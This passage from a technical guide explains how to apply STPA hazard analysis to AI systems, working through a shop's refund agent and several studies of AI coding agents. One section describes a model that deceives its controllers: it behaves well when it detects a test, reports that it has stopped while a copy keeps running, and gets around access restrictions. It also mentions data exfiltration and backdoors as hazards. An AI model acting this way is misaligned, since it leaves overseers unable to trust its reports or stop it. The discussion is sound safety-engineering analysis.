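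Carlucci and colleagues set HAZOP aside because it assumes well-defined nodes with a clear design intent, and does not assume that anything is working against that intent. This objection is fair for the model itself. But "a person reviews each change before it goes live" is a clear design intent, and a HAZOP team could usefully apply the guide words "no", "less" and "other than" to it. Carlucci and colleagues object to FMEA for the familiar reason that it considers components one at a time.

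Carlucci and colleagues cite a review by Koessler and Schuett for these choices, but the review supports the choices only partly. Although it criticises fault trees, it rates bow-tie analysis as "recommended" and STPA only as "encouraged", a weaker endorsement, because STPA takes so long to learn and apply. Carlucci and colleagues use STPA alongside two other systems methods, and they regard all three as complements to testing the model rather than replacements for it.

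### Whether a trained model counts as a designed system

One objection to applying the argument to AI models comes from the *STPA Handbook* itself. In an appendix, Leveson and Thomas write that systems theory, on which STPA rests, is most appropriate for things that people build on purpose, where the builders know the basic design and control changes to it. They think complexity theory is better for the weather or for human communities, whose behaviour "must be experienced and studied as it arises".

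That phrase describes research on LLMs rather well. People design a model's structure and training and decide when to release a new version. But nobody designed what the parameters compute, and developers discover many of a model's abilities by trying it out. By the handbook's criterion, then, the inside of a trained model seems to be in the same category as the weather.

Analysts can use STPA without knowing the inside of every controller. Engineers use it on piloted aircraft, even though nobody designed the pilot's brain. They examine what the pilot can command, what information the pilot receives and what the pilot might wrongly believe. In a company or hospital, people design most of what surrounds an AI model, including which files it can change, who sees its output and who can switch it off. Analysts can apply STPA to those arrangements even when the model is opaque.

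The comparison with pilots has limits. Engineers have decades of experience with pilots' mistakes, and next year's pilots will make much the same ones. A new version of a model may differ from the old one in ways nobody expects. Analysts can still identify the commands it must not give, but they will have to guess more about why it would give them. Some models also work in surroundings that no one designed. When agents from many companies interact on the open internet, no one is in charge of the whole system, so the top levels of any control structure an analyst draws will be mostly empty.

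Leveson and Thomas chose systems theory partly because they found complexity theory "difficult and confusing to apply". The appendix is a warning about where STPA fits less well, but it does not show that another method would work better on a trained model.

A broader objection applies to safety engineering as a whole. Engineers in many industries write safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as organised arguments, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), by Long, a doctoral student in safety assurance at the University of York, explains that engineers prepare for such an argument by drawing a boundary around the parts of the world they are responsible for, specifying the conditions in which the system will operate, and usually concentrating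 on harm from intended use rather than attacks. Long argues that anyone who tries to use these methods on an advanced AI system immediately meets unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason.

Each step could become difficult. If a coding agent can edit the program monitoring it, it is unclear where the agent's boundary lies. An analyst could put the monitor outside the agent, but the agent could move that boundary by editing the monitor. A general-purpose assistant has no short list of operating conditions, because its users keep finding new ones. Agent foundations researchers call part of the boundary problem embedded agency, which concerns agents that are part of the environment they reason about. *Embedded Agency as a Lens on LLM Systems*, an essay on LessWrong, where Long's post also appeared, expresses doubt that anyone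 can give strong safety assurances for a system not designed for formal verification, or do so in time for the rollout of advanced AI.

These objections count much more against declaring a highly capable system safe than against looking for hazards. An analyst can notice without a theory of agency that nobody on the night shift has the authority to stop a runaway agent, and the company can fix that the same week. But the analyst cannot claim that the list of hazards is complete, and for a very capable system the missing hazards may be the most important.

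### When the model works against its controllers

In most engineering, a scenario that the analysts missed causes harm only if it happens by chance. But a sufficiently capable AI model might look for gaps in the hazard analysis, for example by behaving well whenever it detects a test and differently afterwards. It could then help bring about a combination of circumstances that would otherwise be rare.

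STPA allows for the possibility that the recipient of a command will not obey it. The fourth step covers safe commands that are not carried out, and Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to consider an adversary who blocks a necessary command, injects a harmful one or tampers with feedback. They also note that a controller may issue a command, assume that it worked and update its process model to match. If an engineer orders an agent to stop, and the agent reports that it has stopped while a copy keeps running on another machine, the engineer will believe the danger is over and have no reason to repeat the order.

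Koessler and Schuett apply STPA to this kind of case. They suggest that people and automated monitors might fail to act because the model has deceived or manipulated them. In one of their examples, a researcher secretly comes to believe that the model is conscious and gives it internet access to free it. They think STPA is probably most helpful for controlling AI systems, rather than for giving them the goals their developers intended (alignment).

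An analyst can therefore list deception as a cause, but STPA provides no way to detect it. One of Ashby's conditions for control is that the controller can find out what state the process is in. A model that can shape the feedback its controller receives undermines that condition, and adding another arrow to the diagram does not restore it.

The better response is to rely less on feedback. Leveson and Thomas prefer designs that cannot produce the hazard, followed by passive controls, such as a physical interlock, which work without anyone detecting a problem. Active controls are less reliable because someone or something has to notice the danger and respond in time. Removing an agent's access to the backups protects them even if the agent reports dishonestly, while false reports could mislead a monitor that reads them. But access restrictions are often software too, and OpenAI's evaluators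 learned that models can find ways around them.

### Deciding whether to analyse a particular system

A team with limited time can start with the worst plausible outcome and count the people and programs between the model's output and that outcome. If a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, the explanation is dangerous as soon as someone who intends harm reads it. Testing what information the model can produce and which requests it refuses will cover much of that risk. Tests of the model will cover much less of the risk if its output passes through several people or programs before it can cause harm, or is later used as training data.

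The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a case of the latter kind. Authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and the Dutch data protection authority concluded that officials had used a risk classification system. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. A more accurate classifier would have accused fewer innocent people, but it would not have given those still accused a way to contest the accusation. Dobbe argues that the officials' process model should have included what a wrong classification would do to a family's finances and health. They could then have derived requirements for legal protection and due process. This reasoning applies however simple the classifier is, so simple models need the analysis too.

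The time STPA takes is a better reason to limit its use. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to start with a bow-tie diagram, which is quick to draw, and to use STPA on the issues that prove complex. Dobbe warns that AI's flexibility makes it hard to write good process models and control structures, so the analysis will probably take longer than it would for a conventional machine. If the team still cannot say what the system must never do, or who would stop it, Dobbe thinks using AI there may have been a bad idea.

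## Setting losses, hazards and boundaries, and drawing the control structure

In STPA's first step, analysts write down what the system must never do, and in the second they draw who or what is supposed to prevent it. These steps usually produce just a few lists and a diagram, but analysts trace everything they find later back to them. If they leave out a loss, nobody will look for the hazards that lead to it.

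The definitions and formulas that analysts use come from Leveson and Thomas. A formal standard, SAE J3307, followed in March 2025 after five years of work by practitioners from more than 47 companies. It sets out what a team must produce and document at each sub-step, while a companion document, SAE J3187, covers how to do the work (Vernacchia, 2025, *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard*).

### From losses to constraints

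A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. To find losses, Leveson and Thomas suggest listing the stakeholders, asking what each values, and restating each value as a loss. Passengers value their lives, for example, so "loss of life or injury to people" goes on the list. Analysts number the losses L-1, L-2 and so on, and may rank them. If they decide to ignore a loss, they record that decision.

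Next, the analysts draw the system boundary around the parts the designers have some control over. The engineers of a nuclear plant can control whether it releases radioactive material, but not the wind or the location of the nearest city. The release is therefore a hazard of their system, and the wind and the city are part of its surroundings.

In *STPA Guide*, a manual with examples from autonomous work machines, Berger (2024) recommends also listing operating conditions at this point, such as fog, darkness or other traffic. Leveson and Thomas leave these until step three. Listing them early helps because some commands are dangerous only in particular conditions, and a team that never thought of fog won't check which commands are dangerous in it.

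A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. Its formula is:

hazard = system + unsafe condition + link to losses

An aviation example from Leveson and Thomas, lightly reworded, is:

H-1: Aircraft fly closer together than the rules allow [L-1, L-2, L-4, L-5]

"Aircraft" is the system, flying too close together is the unsafe condition, and the brackets list the losses it could cause: injury or death, damage to the aircraft, a failed mission and dissatisfied customers. Flying too close together is a hazard because in the worst case the aircraft collide, even though they usually miss each other. "Aircraft in flight" could also end in a loss, but it is not a hazard because nobody wants to prevent flight.

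Analysts then invert the hazard to get a safety constraint:

constraint = system + condition to enforce + link to hazards

SC-1: Aircraft must keep at least the required distance from each other and from anything else [H-1]

A constraint can also cover what must happen once the hazard exists. If aircraft do come too close, someone or something must detect it and keep them from colliding. Neither constraint mentions a collision-avoidance system, because a team that names a solution this early may overlook a better one.

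Carlucci and colleagues write both kinds of constraint for coding agents inside an AI company. One of their eight hazards is that safeguards do not match what the deployed model can do. The first constraint for this hazard is that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's capabilities. The second is that if the model's capabilities exceed the safeguards, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. This matters because a model upgrade can create the mismatch suddenly.

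### Mistakes in writing hazards

Engineers trained in older methods often write causes in place of hazards. For example, "brake failure" names a component and one way it can go wrong. A team that starts there will look for reasons brakes fail, and may never consider the aircraft that overran a wet runway because its thrust reversers stayed locked as designed. The hazard "aircraft leaves the runway" covers both cases.

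Another mistake is to use the word "unsafe" in a hazard. "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight" is circular, since the purpose of the list is to define what unsafe means. Leveson and Thomas also warn against "unintended" and "accidental". Constraints can have the same problem. One of Berger's hazards is an autonomous machine moving when people are nearby. Strictly inverting this hazard would forbid the machine to move near anyone, which may be impractical on a shared site. Berger instead requires that its movement not "cause safety risk to people nearby", which gives an engineer nothing to build or test. Berger later suggests specifying a radius around the machine, which is much more useful.

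Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards. Reviewers can remember a list that short and notice what is missing. If the list is longer, analysts should group related items under a broader hazard and split that hazard into sub-hazards later if necessary.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists 18 hazards for an LLM agent that does research inside an AI company, including sending sensitive data to outsiders, hiding such data in harmless-looking output, and installing backdoors. By the rules above, the single hazard "the company's confidential code reaches outsiders" would cover the first two, and a backdoor is one possible cause of it. Mylius's wording suits an analysis limited to theft by the agent, but a team with a wider scope would want the broader hazard because it also covers an employee who emails the code to a competitor.

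### An illustration: a shop's refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an LLM agent to handle refund requests. The agent can issue refunds of up to 200 dollars on its own and larger ones with a supervisor's approval. It can also freeze a customer's account. The supervisor can also suspend the agent.

The system is the "refund service", consisting of the agent, the supervisor, and the shop's payment and account software. Customers, banks and the company that trained the model are outside the boundary. The losses are:

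- L-1: A customer loses money.
- L-2: A customer loses the use of an account.
- L-3: The shop loses money.
- L-4: The shop loses its customers' trust.

A leak of personal data would be another plausible loss, since the agent reads customers' records. This illustration omits it for brevity, but a real team that excluded it would have to record a stronger reason.

| Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|
| H-1: The refund service pays out money that the shop does not owe. [L-3] | SC-1: The refund service must pay out only money that the shop owes. [H-1] |
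| H-2: The refund service holds back a refund that the shop owes beyond the promised date. [L-1, L-4] | SC-2: The refund service must pay every refund that the shop owes by the promised date. [H-2] |
| H-3: The refund service keeps an account frozen although nobody is misusing it. [L-2, L-4] | SC-3: The refund service must not keep an account frozen if nobody is misusing it. [H-3] |
| H-4: The refund service leaves an account open while an intruder is using it. [L-1, L-3, L-4] | SC-4: The refund service must not leave an account open to an intruder. [H-4] |

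A fifth constraint, SC-5, is that if the service pays out money the shop does not owe, it must detect the error and prevent further wrong payments [H-1].

H-1 is a hazard rather than a loss because the customer might send the money back, though in the worst case the customer has already spent it. H-1 also covers paying the same refund twice, paying more than the purchase price and paying the wrong person, each of which could become a sub-hazard.

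SC-3 and SC-4 are in tension. An agent that freezes accounts at the slightest doubt keeps intruders out but also locks out many honest customers. If the shop had listed only its own financial losses, freezing accounts would have looked like the safe choice.

### From responsibilities to feedback

Controllers with more authority go higher in the control structure. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a few broad boxes and adding detail only where the analysis needs it. A flight crew of three can begin as one box, and the analysts can leave individual buttons and sensors for later.

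If the structure is not obvious, analysts can derive it in this order:

1. Give each controller responsibilities that together enforce the constraints.
2. List the control actions it needs to meet them.
3. Ask what the controller must correctly believe in order to choose among those actions. These beliefs are its process model.
4. Find the feedback that would keep the beliefs accurate.

An aircraft's brake computer, for instance, is responsible for pulsing the brakes during a skid. It therefore has to detect skids, which it can do partly from wheel speed.

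In the refund service, the supervisor is at the top, the agent is in the middle, and the payment and account records are at the bottom. Customers' messages enter from the side because customers have no authority over the agent. STPA still applies when the controlled process is only data, as it is here. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) includes Google Maps among its examples, with the virtual map as the controlled process.

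| Controller and responsibility | Control action | What the controller must know | Feedback or other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor: decide on refunds above 200 dollars [SC-1, SC-2] | Approve refund | Whether the shop owes the money | The agent's request, with its summary of the case |
| Supervisor: stop the agent if it is causing harm [SC-1, SC-3, SC-5] | Suspend agent | Whether the agent is making wrong refunds or freezes | Requests above 200 dollars, but nothing about smaller refunds or freezes |
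| Agent: pay refunds that the shop owes [SC-1, SC-2] | Issue refund | What the customer paid, returned and has already received, and whether a large refund has approval | Order and payment records, the customer's messages, the supervisor's approval |
| Agent: protect accounts from intruders [SC-3, SC-4] | Freeze account | Who is using the account | Login records, the customer's messages |

Filling in the table exposes two flaws. First, the supervisor is responsible for stopping a harmful agent but receives no information about refunds of 200 dollars or less. If the agent wrongly paid 150 dollars a hundred times in a day, the shop would lose 15,000 dollars without the supervisor seeing any of the requests. Second, nobody can unfreeze an account, even one frozen by mistake. The team can fix these flaws now or mark them on the diagram and carry on, since an incomplete structure is enough to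 begin step three.

### What the diagram leaves out

A control structure shows commands and information but not physical layout. If the refund records and the fraud alerts are on the same server, one breakdown could remove both, but the diagram would show them as separate boxes. To find shared points of failure like this one, a team needs another kind of analysis, such as the zonal and common mode analyses that aviation engineers use.

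An agent can also ignore a command that has an arrow in the diagram. The "Approve refund" arrow means that the supervisor can give approval, not that the agent will wait for it. The 200-dollar limit may exist only in the agent's written instructions, or the payment software may block larger amounts. The arrow would look the same in both cases, so the analysts should find out which is true.

In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart and Punnekkat object that the diagram also omits each system's state. They applied STPA to driverless vehicles in a quarry, where a remote operator can take over a vehicle from the software that directs the fleet. If the operator, the software and the vehicle have inconsistent information about who is in control, the vehicle may move with nobody controlling it. Analysts can catch some of these inconsistencies by writing each controller's model of the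 system's state beside its box. But when many vehicles change state at once, there are soon too many combinations to show in a diagram, so Baumgart and Punnekkat add Petri nets, a mathematical notation for states and the transitions between them.

### Where to draw the boundary around an AI system

Analysts can draw the boundary around the model, the product, the company or society. A boundary around the model is usually the least useful, because few people can control what happens inside it. Rismani and colleagues found that even AI developers reported little insight into what their models had learned, so the researchers drew boundaries around the work of developing and using each system. They drew three boundaries in each of three case studies, which produced nine control diagrams in all.

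One case was a text-to-image platform. "Use of the platform" was too vague a boundary, since people could use it for almost anything. Rismani and colleagues narrowed the boundary to making and distributing a particular output, such as a video storyboard, where people could control the prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish.

The analysts drew the refund service's boundary around a product. If the supervisor has too many requests to read, the remedy may be to hire a second supervisor or change the 200-dollar limit. Only managers can do either, so the analysts would have to widen the boundary to the company. A boundary around society suits a regulator, who can change the rules for every shop, but it gives one shop's engineers little they can act on.

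Mylius draws the boundary around an AI company, as do Carlucci and colleagues. Mylius's six losses are all losses to the company, including stolen intellectual property and damage to its reputation, though Mylius notes that a full analysis might add others, such as compromised national security. Carlucci and colleagues keep society's losses in a separate, higher-level analysis because they think mixing them with the company's would make the results too diffuse to turn into requirements.

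Drawing the boundary around the company keeps the analysis manageable, but the list of losses can still include harm outside it. In the nuclear example, the city is outside the boundary, yet the deaths of its residents are the loss that engineers most want to prevent. An AI company can likewise analyse only what it controls and still count harm to the public as a loss. If it leaves that harm to a separate analysis, someone has to do that analysis.

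The same test of control helps decide whether training belongs in the diagram. A developer can change the training data, so the people who choose that data belong in the developer's diagram. The shop can't change the data, but it can choose which version of the model to use and when to upgrade. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) limits its framework to systems in operation and leaves out AI that modifies its own training.

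### Whether the model is a controller

An AI model can be both a controller and a controlled process. The refund agent sends commands to the payment software and receives them from the supervisor, much as an aircraft's automation sends commands to the brakes and receives them from the crew. Barrett and colleagues call this a dual role.

A model that only gives advice is harder to classify. Rismani and colleagues studied a system, still in development, that warns doctors when a premature baby may be getting sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. The warning is information if doctors are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the system in effect directs them, so Rismani and colleagues draw it as a controller.

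Leveson and Thomas use a stricter test, based on authority and goals. A pilot who declares an emergency triggers a response from air traffic control, but the declaration is feedback because pilots have no authority over the controllers. By this test, the hospital's managers control the doctors, and the warning remains information. Leveson and Thomas say that mistakes in this classification rarely matter much. An analyst who draws a command as feedback will not examine it in step three, but will still ask in step four what happens if it is missing, late or wrong.

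The shop's supervisor could end up in a similar position to the doctors. If the supervisor approves 300 requests a day after reading only the agent's summaries, the agent is effectively deciding the large refunds too. The analysts should write this beside the approval arrow, whichever way they draw it.

### Whose losses count, and who draws the map

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) count losses to people who never chose to use the system. Their example is a calendar agent that moves a meeting because its user has a medical appointment, then reveals the reason in an email to colleagues. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss, and the other attendees value timely notice, so a late update is also a loss. The team then decides which losses are important enough to address, and this favours the people who take part in the decision.

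Many losses from AI also fall outside the usual scope of safety. Rismani and colleagues sort AI losses into safety-critical losses such as death, performance losses such as wasted time or money, and "sociotechnical" losses such as privacy or autonomy. For the image platform, they list no safety-critical losses, but they list lost creativity and diversity. An analyst would struggle to invert "loss of creativity" into a testable constraint, so such losses need much more specific hazards.

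de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tried bringing more people into the room. They studied a Dutch city's algorithm register, a public list in which the city describes the algorithms it uses. From it they chose Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that people wrote from the law and does not use machine learning.

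Eight people took part in the study, six of them in the mapping workshops. Of those six, two worked on algorithm governance for the city, two worked for a municipal ombudsman, who mediates disputes between citizens and the city, and two worked for civil society organisations. The researchers drafted a map, mainly from the register, and printed it on large sheets. In two three-hour workshops, participants added to it, prompted by questions such as where they would place themselves and what was missing. The researchers then merged the six maps into one control structure.

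The city's staff added the politicians who commission and approve such tools. The civil society staff added ways to complain, including the data protection authority and the courts, and asked whether the city's risk assessments covered the current version of Avola. The ombudsman's staff added the least and were more interested in what happened to the citizen than in how the system worked. One of them observed that the link between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

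The researchers carried out the rest of the STPA themselves. The losses they identified were wrongful denial of benefits, deteriorating performance and the inability to contest a decision. They conclude that the register alone would not have revealed how these losses could happen. That is probably true, but the study had no comparison group of analysts working without participants, so it can't show how much the workshops added. One important finding came from an unpublished rights assessment, in which the city had given no error rate for Avola because it considered errors too marginal to count. No benefit applicants, caseworkers or developers took part.

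Even so, the mapping questions take little effort to reuse. If the shop asked a customer with a frozen account to find themselves on the refund service's diagram, the customer would see that the only arrow leading into the system goes to the agent that froze the account.

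## Finding unsafe control actions and explaining how they could happen

The refund service's four control actions are approving a refund, suspending the agent, issuing a refund and freezing an account. None of these is dangerous in itself, and Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe. In step three of an STPA, analysts work out when each action would be dangerous. In step four, they look for reasons the action could still happen in those circumstances.

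### Four ways a control action can be unsafe

Analysts judge unsafe control actions (UCAs), like hazards, under worst-case surrounding conditions. There are four types:

1. The controller does not give a command that is needed.
2. The controller gives a command that causes a hazard.
3. The controller gives a potentially safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops a continuous command too soon or applies it for too long.

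Leveson and Thomas illustrate these with an aircraft's autobrake, a program that applies the wheel brakes on landing. Their six examples, lightly reworded, are:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | Autobrake does not brake during the landing roll when it is armed |
| Given | Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff |
| Given | Autobrake brakes too weakly during the landing roll |
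| Given | Autobrake brakes unevenly during the landing roll, so the aircraft turns |
| Too late | Autobrake starts braking too many seconds after touchdown |
| Stopped too soon | Autobrake stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed |

The number of seconds that counts as too late can stay "TBD" (to be determined) until engineers have a figure. Each UCA has five parts:

UCA = source + type + control action + context + link to hazards

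In the unsafe control action "Autobrake provides the brake command during a normal takeoff [H-4.3]", the source is the autobrake, the type is "provides", the control action is the brake command, and the context is a normal takeoff. H-4.3 is the hazard of slowing down after V1, the speed above which the crew can no longer safely abandon the takeoff.

The context should describe the true state of the aircraft, but beginners often give an outcome or a cause instead. "Autobrake brakes, resulting in a collision" gives the outcome, so engineers cannot tell when to forbid braking. "Autobrake brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" gives one possible cause. There may be others, so causes belong in step four.

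Analysts record an unsafe control action (UCA) even if a safeguard exists. For example, they record the autobrake doing nothing, although pilots can brake by hand. In the worst case the manual brakes fail too, and nobody would deliberately design an autobrake that does nothing. Analysts also look for UCAs in people's commands. The crew might leave the brake computer on while it is behaving abnormally, or switch it off when they need its anti-skid function.

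### What "provably complete" covers

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". They give no proof, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A controller either gives a command or does not. If it does, the problem must lie in the command itself, when it starts or how long it lasts. The type for unsafe commands given includes commands of the wrong strength or direction, so it is broad enough to cover any remaining problem.

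Thomas notes that early applications of STPA had no category for commands applied for too long. The category was added in 2011, after a more systematic search found unsafe control actions that analysts had missed.

The completeness claim covers only the four types. Analysts can consider them all and still miss a UCA because they left out a control action, a context or a hazard. In the handbook's aircraft example, "power off" is a single command with no duration, so Leveson and Thomas mark the fourth type as not applicable. If the brake computer stays off too long, they count that as a late or missing "power on" command. Analysts who treated "freeze account" the same way would be relying on an "unfreeze" command, which the refund service does not have. Their table would therefore omit the case of an account that stayed frozen for months. Leveson and Thomas advise rechecking every "not applicable"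 entry.

### Context tables

Analysts can find contexts by brainstorming, but Thomas developed a more systematic method. It represents each UCA as four items, (SC, T, CA, Co):

- SC is the source controller.
- T is the type, either "provided" or "not provided". Timing is handled separately.
- CA is the control action.
- Co is the context, which gives one value to each relevant variable.

n variables with two possible values each produce 2ⁿ contexts. Software can list them all, and engineers then decide which are hazardous.

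Thomas's example is a controller for train doors. The hazards are that the doors close on someone, that they open when the train is moving or away from a platform, and that people cannot get out in an emergency. These hazards supply four variables: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, whether the train is at a platform, and whether someone is in the doorway. Four yes-or-no variables give 16 contexts, but many of them can share a row. The table for *not* giving the "open doors" command needs only five rows:

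| Train | Emergency | At a platform | Person in doorway | Contexts | Is it hazardous not to open the doors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | No | Yes | No | 1 | No |
| Stopped | No | Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Stopped | No | No | Either | 2 | No |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | Either | 4 | Yes |
| Moving | Either | Either | Either | 8 | No |

Keeping the doors closed is therefore hazardous in 5 of the 16 contexts. In the first row, the train makes an ordinary stop but nobody can get on or off. Thomas marks this as not hazardous because the example does not count inconvenience as a loss. If the railway did count it, the row would be marked hazardous.

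A second table covers giving the command, with extra columns for giving it too early or too late. For example, opening a stopped train's doors in an emergency is safe, but opening them too late is not. Comparing the two tables can reveal a conflict, which is a context where giving the command and withholding it are both hazardous. No rule for the controller is safe in that context, so engineers have to change the design or choose the lesser hazard.

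In a study of a nuclear plant's main steam isolation valve, Thomas found contexts in which both closing the valve and leaving it open were hazardous. Operators close the valve if a pipe leaks or a steam generator tube ruptures, but this also removes a normal route for cooling the reactor, so other systems must take over. Three possible leaks or ruptures and the state of the other cooling systems gave 16 contexts. The conflict arose in the seven that combined at least one leak or rupture with inadequate backup cooling. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas reported that earlier safety analyses might not have considered these seven contexts for the valve. The group provisionally judged that it might be best to leave the valve open if only a tube had ruptured and to close it in the other six cases. Existing controllers did not account for the state of the backup cooling and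 might close the valve after any rupture.

Thomas says that engineers only have to remove the harmless entries from a generated list, because it already contains every hazardous one. But the list covers only the variables and values the engineers supplied. In Thomas's earlier version of the method, the variables come from the hazards, so engineers who miss a hazard can also leave out a variable. The values can be incomplete too. For example, listing only "open" and "closed" for a door leaves out "partly open".

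The tables also grow quickly. When Thomas replaces the train's four variables with readings from ten sensors, each with two possible values, the table has 1,024 contexts. Engineers could not reasonably review such a table by hand, so Thomas proposes that software generate the larger table from the smaller one and then simplify it.

### The refund agent's unsafe control actions

For the refund service, four control actions and four types give 16 cells. Each entry below is the context in which that type would be unsafe:

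| Control action | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor approves refund | The shop owes a refund above 200 dollars [H-2] | The shop does not owe the refund [H-1] | The promised date has passed [H-2] | The approval stays valid after the agent has paid the refund [H-1] |
| Supervisor suspends agent | The agent is making wrong refunds or freezes [H-1, H-3] | The agent is working properly and customers are owed refunds [H-2] | The agent has already made many wrong refunds [H-1] | The suspension ends before anyone fixes the fault [H-1, H-3] |
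| Agent issues refund | The shop owes the refund, and the agent has any approval it needs [H-2] | The claim is false or already paid [H-1] | The supervisor has not yet approved a refund above 200 dollars [H-5] | Not applicable |
| Agent freezes account | An intruder is using the account [H-4] | Nobody is misusing the account [H-3] | The intruder has already had time to place orders [H-4] | The freeze continues after the intruder has lost access [H-3] |

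H-5 is new. If the agent pays 500 dollars without approval on a genuine claim, it has broken the shop's rule, but the shop did owe the money, so H-1 does not apply. Leveson and Thomas advise that a UCA with no matching hazard may mean the list of hazards is incomplete. The analysts therefore add:

H-5: The refund service pays out more than 200 dollars on a claim without a supervisor's approval. [L-3]

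In the worst case, the claim is false and the shop loses a large sum that the supervisor might have saved.

A context table makes the "issue refund" row more precise. The analysts choose four yes-or-no conditions: the claim is genuine, the shop has already refunded it, the amount is above the limit, and the agent has approval.

| Claim genuine | Already refunded | Above 200 dollars | Approval held | Contexts | Issuing the refund | Withholding it |
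|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Either | 8 | Unsafe [H-1] | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Either | Either | 4 | Unsafe [H-1] | Safe |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | 1 | Unsafe [H-5] | Safe while the agent waits for approval |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 1 | Safe | Unsafe [H-2] |
| Yes | No | No | Either | 2 | Safe | Unsafe [H-2] |

Issuing the refund is unsafe in 13 contexts, and withholding it is unsafe in the other three. The agent always has one safe choice, so it faces no conflict like the one Thomas found in the nuclear plant. In the third row the customer is still waiting for money, but the supervisor, rather than the agent, must act before the promised date.

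The first row includes false claims that the supervisor has approved. Paying these is also unsafe, so the shop has to decide whether the agent should refuse an approved refund if it has evidence that the claim is false. If it shouldn't, the supervisor is the only safeguard against a false claim above 200 dollars, and the supervisor may have read only the agent's summary.

The table has no condition for whether the agent is paying the right person or the right amount. A customer who returned one of two lamps has a genuine claim, but only for one lamp. Adding "amount correct" as a fifth condition would double the number of contexts to 32.

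### Why an unsafe action would happen

Many loss scenarios begin with a controller acting unsafely. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons for this:

- The controller breaks down or loses power.
- Its control algorithm, the rule it uses to choose actions, is inadequate. For people, this includes training and procedures. A crew might see a fault warning and leave the brake computer on because the manual does not tell them to switch it off.
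- Another controller gives it an unsafe command.
- Its process model does not match reality.

A process model can be wrong because feedback is incorrect, late or missing, or because the controller misinterprets correct feedback. For example, an aircraft's wheel speed may briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid function is operating. If the autobrake treats this as a sign that the aircraft has stopped, it will not brake, even though the speed sensor is accurate.

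When a scenario involves missing feedback, the analysts have to explain why it was missing, because engineers would fix each cause differently. For example, the autobrake might do nothing because it never received a touchdown signal. The wheels may have skimmed over a wet runway, a filter may have delayed the reading, a crosswind may have produced conflicting signals, or a sensor may have failed.

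Safe commands can go wrong on the way to the controlled process or once they reach it. A wiring error may block the brake command, or someone may already have switched the brakes to a mode that bypasses the autobrake. The brakes can also come on without a command if a hydraulic valve fails. In the refund service, the supervisor might suspend the agent while 40 refund requests are still waiting in the payment software, which would still pay all 40.

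Leveson and Thomas warn against simply listing factors such as "sensor failure" or "delayed feedback". Such a list doesn't show how the factors combine, and the analysis becomes much like an FMEA.

### A more structured way to write scenarios

In his dissertation, Thomas described step four as traditionally a brainstorming exercise and tried to derive part of it from the context tables. The tables show which errors in a controller's process model are dangerous. If a door controller's model wrongly places the train at a platform, the controller may open the doors onto the track, whereas the opposite error usually just keeps people waiting. The same error can cause several UCAs, so analysts can save work by examining it once.

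However, the dissertation's example contains a mistake. For the UCA of opening the doors while the train is moving, Thomas lists the false belief as "train is moving", which would be true in that context. It should be "train is stopped". The next table, which turns these beliefs into feedback scenarios, has no scenario for a controller that believes a moving train has stopped. Even a systematic derivation therefore needs a reviewer, since this one missed one of the most dangerous beliefs a door controller could have.

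Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, gives analysts a fixed set of sentence patterns for this step. Each UCA leads to four classes of scenario. Here they are for the agent refunding a claim that the shop has already refunded:

| Where the problem lies | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The controller gives the command although its information correctly shows the context | The records show the payment, but a customer's message persuades the agent that it never arrived |
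| Feedback | The context is true, but the controller's information does not adequately show it | The first payment is not yet in the records when the agent checks them |
| Control path | The controller does not give the command, but the process receives it | The agent sends no second request, but the network delivers the first one twice |
| Controlled process | The process does not receive the command, but acts as if it had | The payment software restarts and repeats its last payment |

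The classes cover every case for a single control loop. If the controller gives the unsafe command, its information either showed the context or did not. If the controller does not give the command, the process either received it anyway or did not. Rewording the four classes for each of the four UCA types produces 16 patterns. As with the UCA types, the classes are complete, but the causes listed within each may not be. Thomas's lists of causes end in "etc.", and the quick way to fill them in is to ask people who know the system.

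Analysts first write these broad scenarios and look for solutions, then add detail and look again. In a similar tutorial, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), analysts add detail only if they have not yet found a solution, which could save a lot of work. For example, if the payment software cannot pay the same claim twice, nobody needs to list every reason the agent might ask it to.

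For each scenario, analysts must look for causes that involve a failure and causes that do not. Thomas demonstrates this with a feedback scenario for Mars Polar Lander, in which the lander is in the air but the touchdown signal does not reflect that. If the sensor has not failed, it must be responding correctly to something, which Thomas takes to be vibration above some threshold. The analyst then asks the engineers what could shake the legs in the air, and they might answer that unfolding the legs could. An analyst could reasonably ask this without knowing about the false signals. But Thomas already knew what had destroyed the lander, so the example does not show that a team would have found the answer in time.

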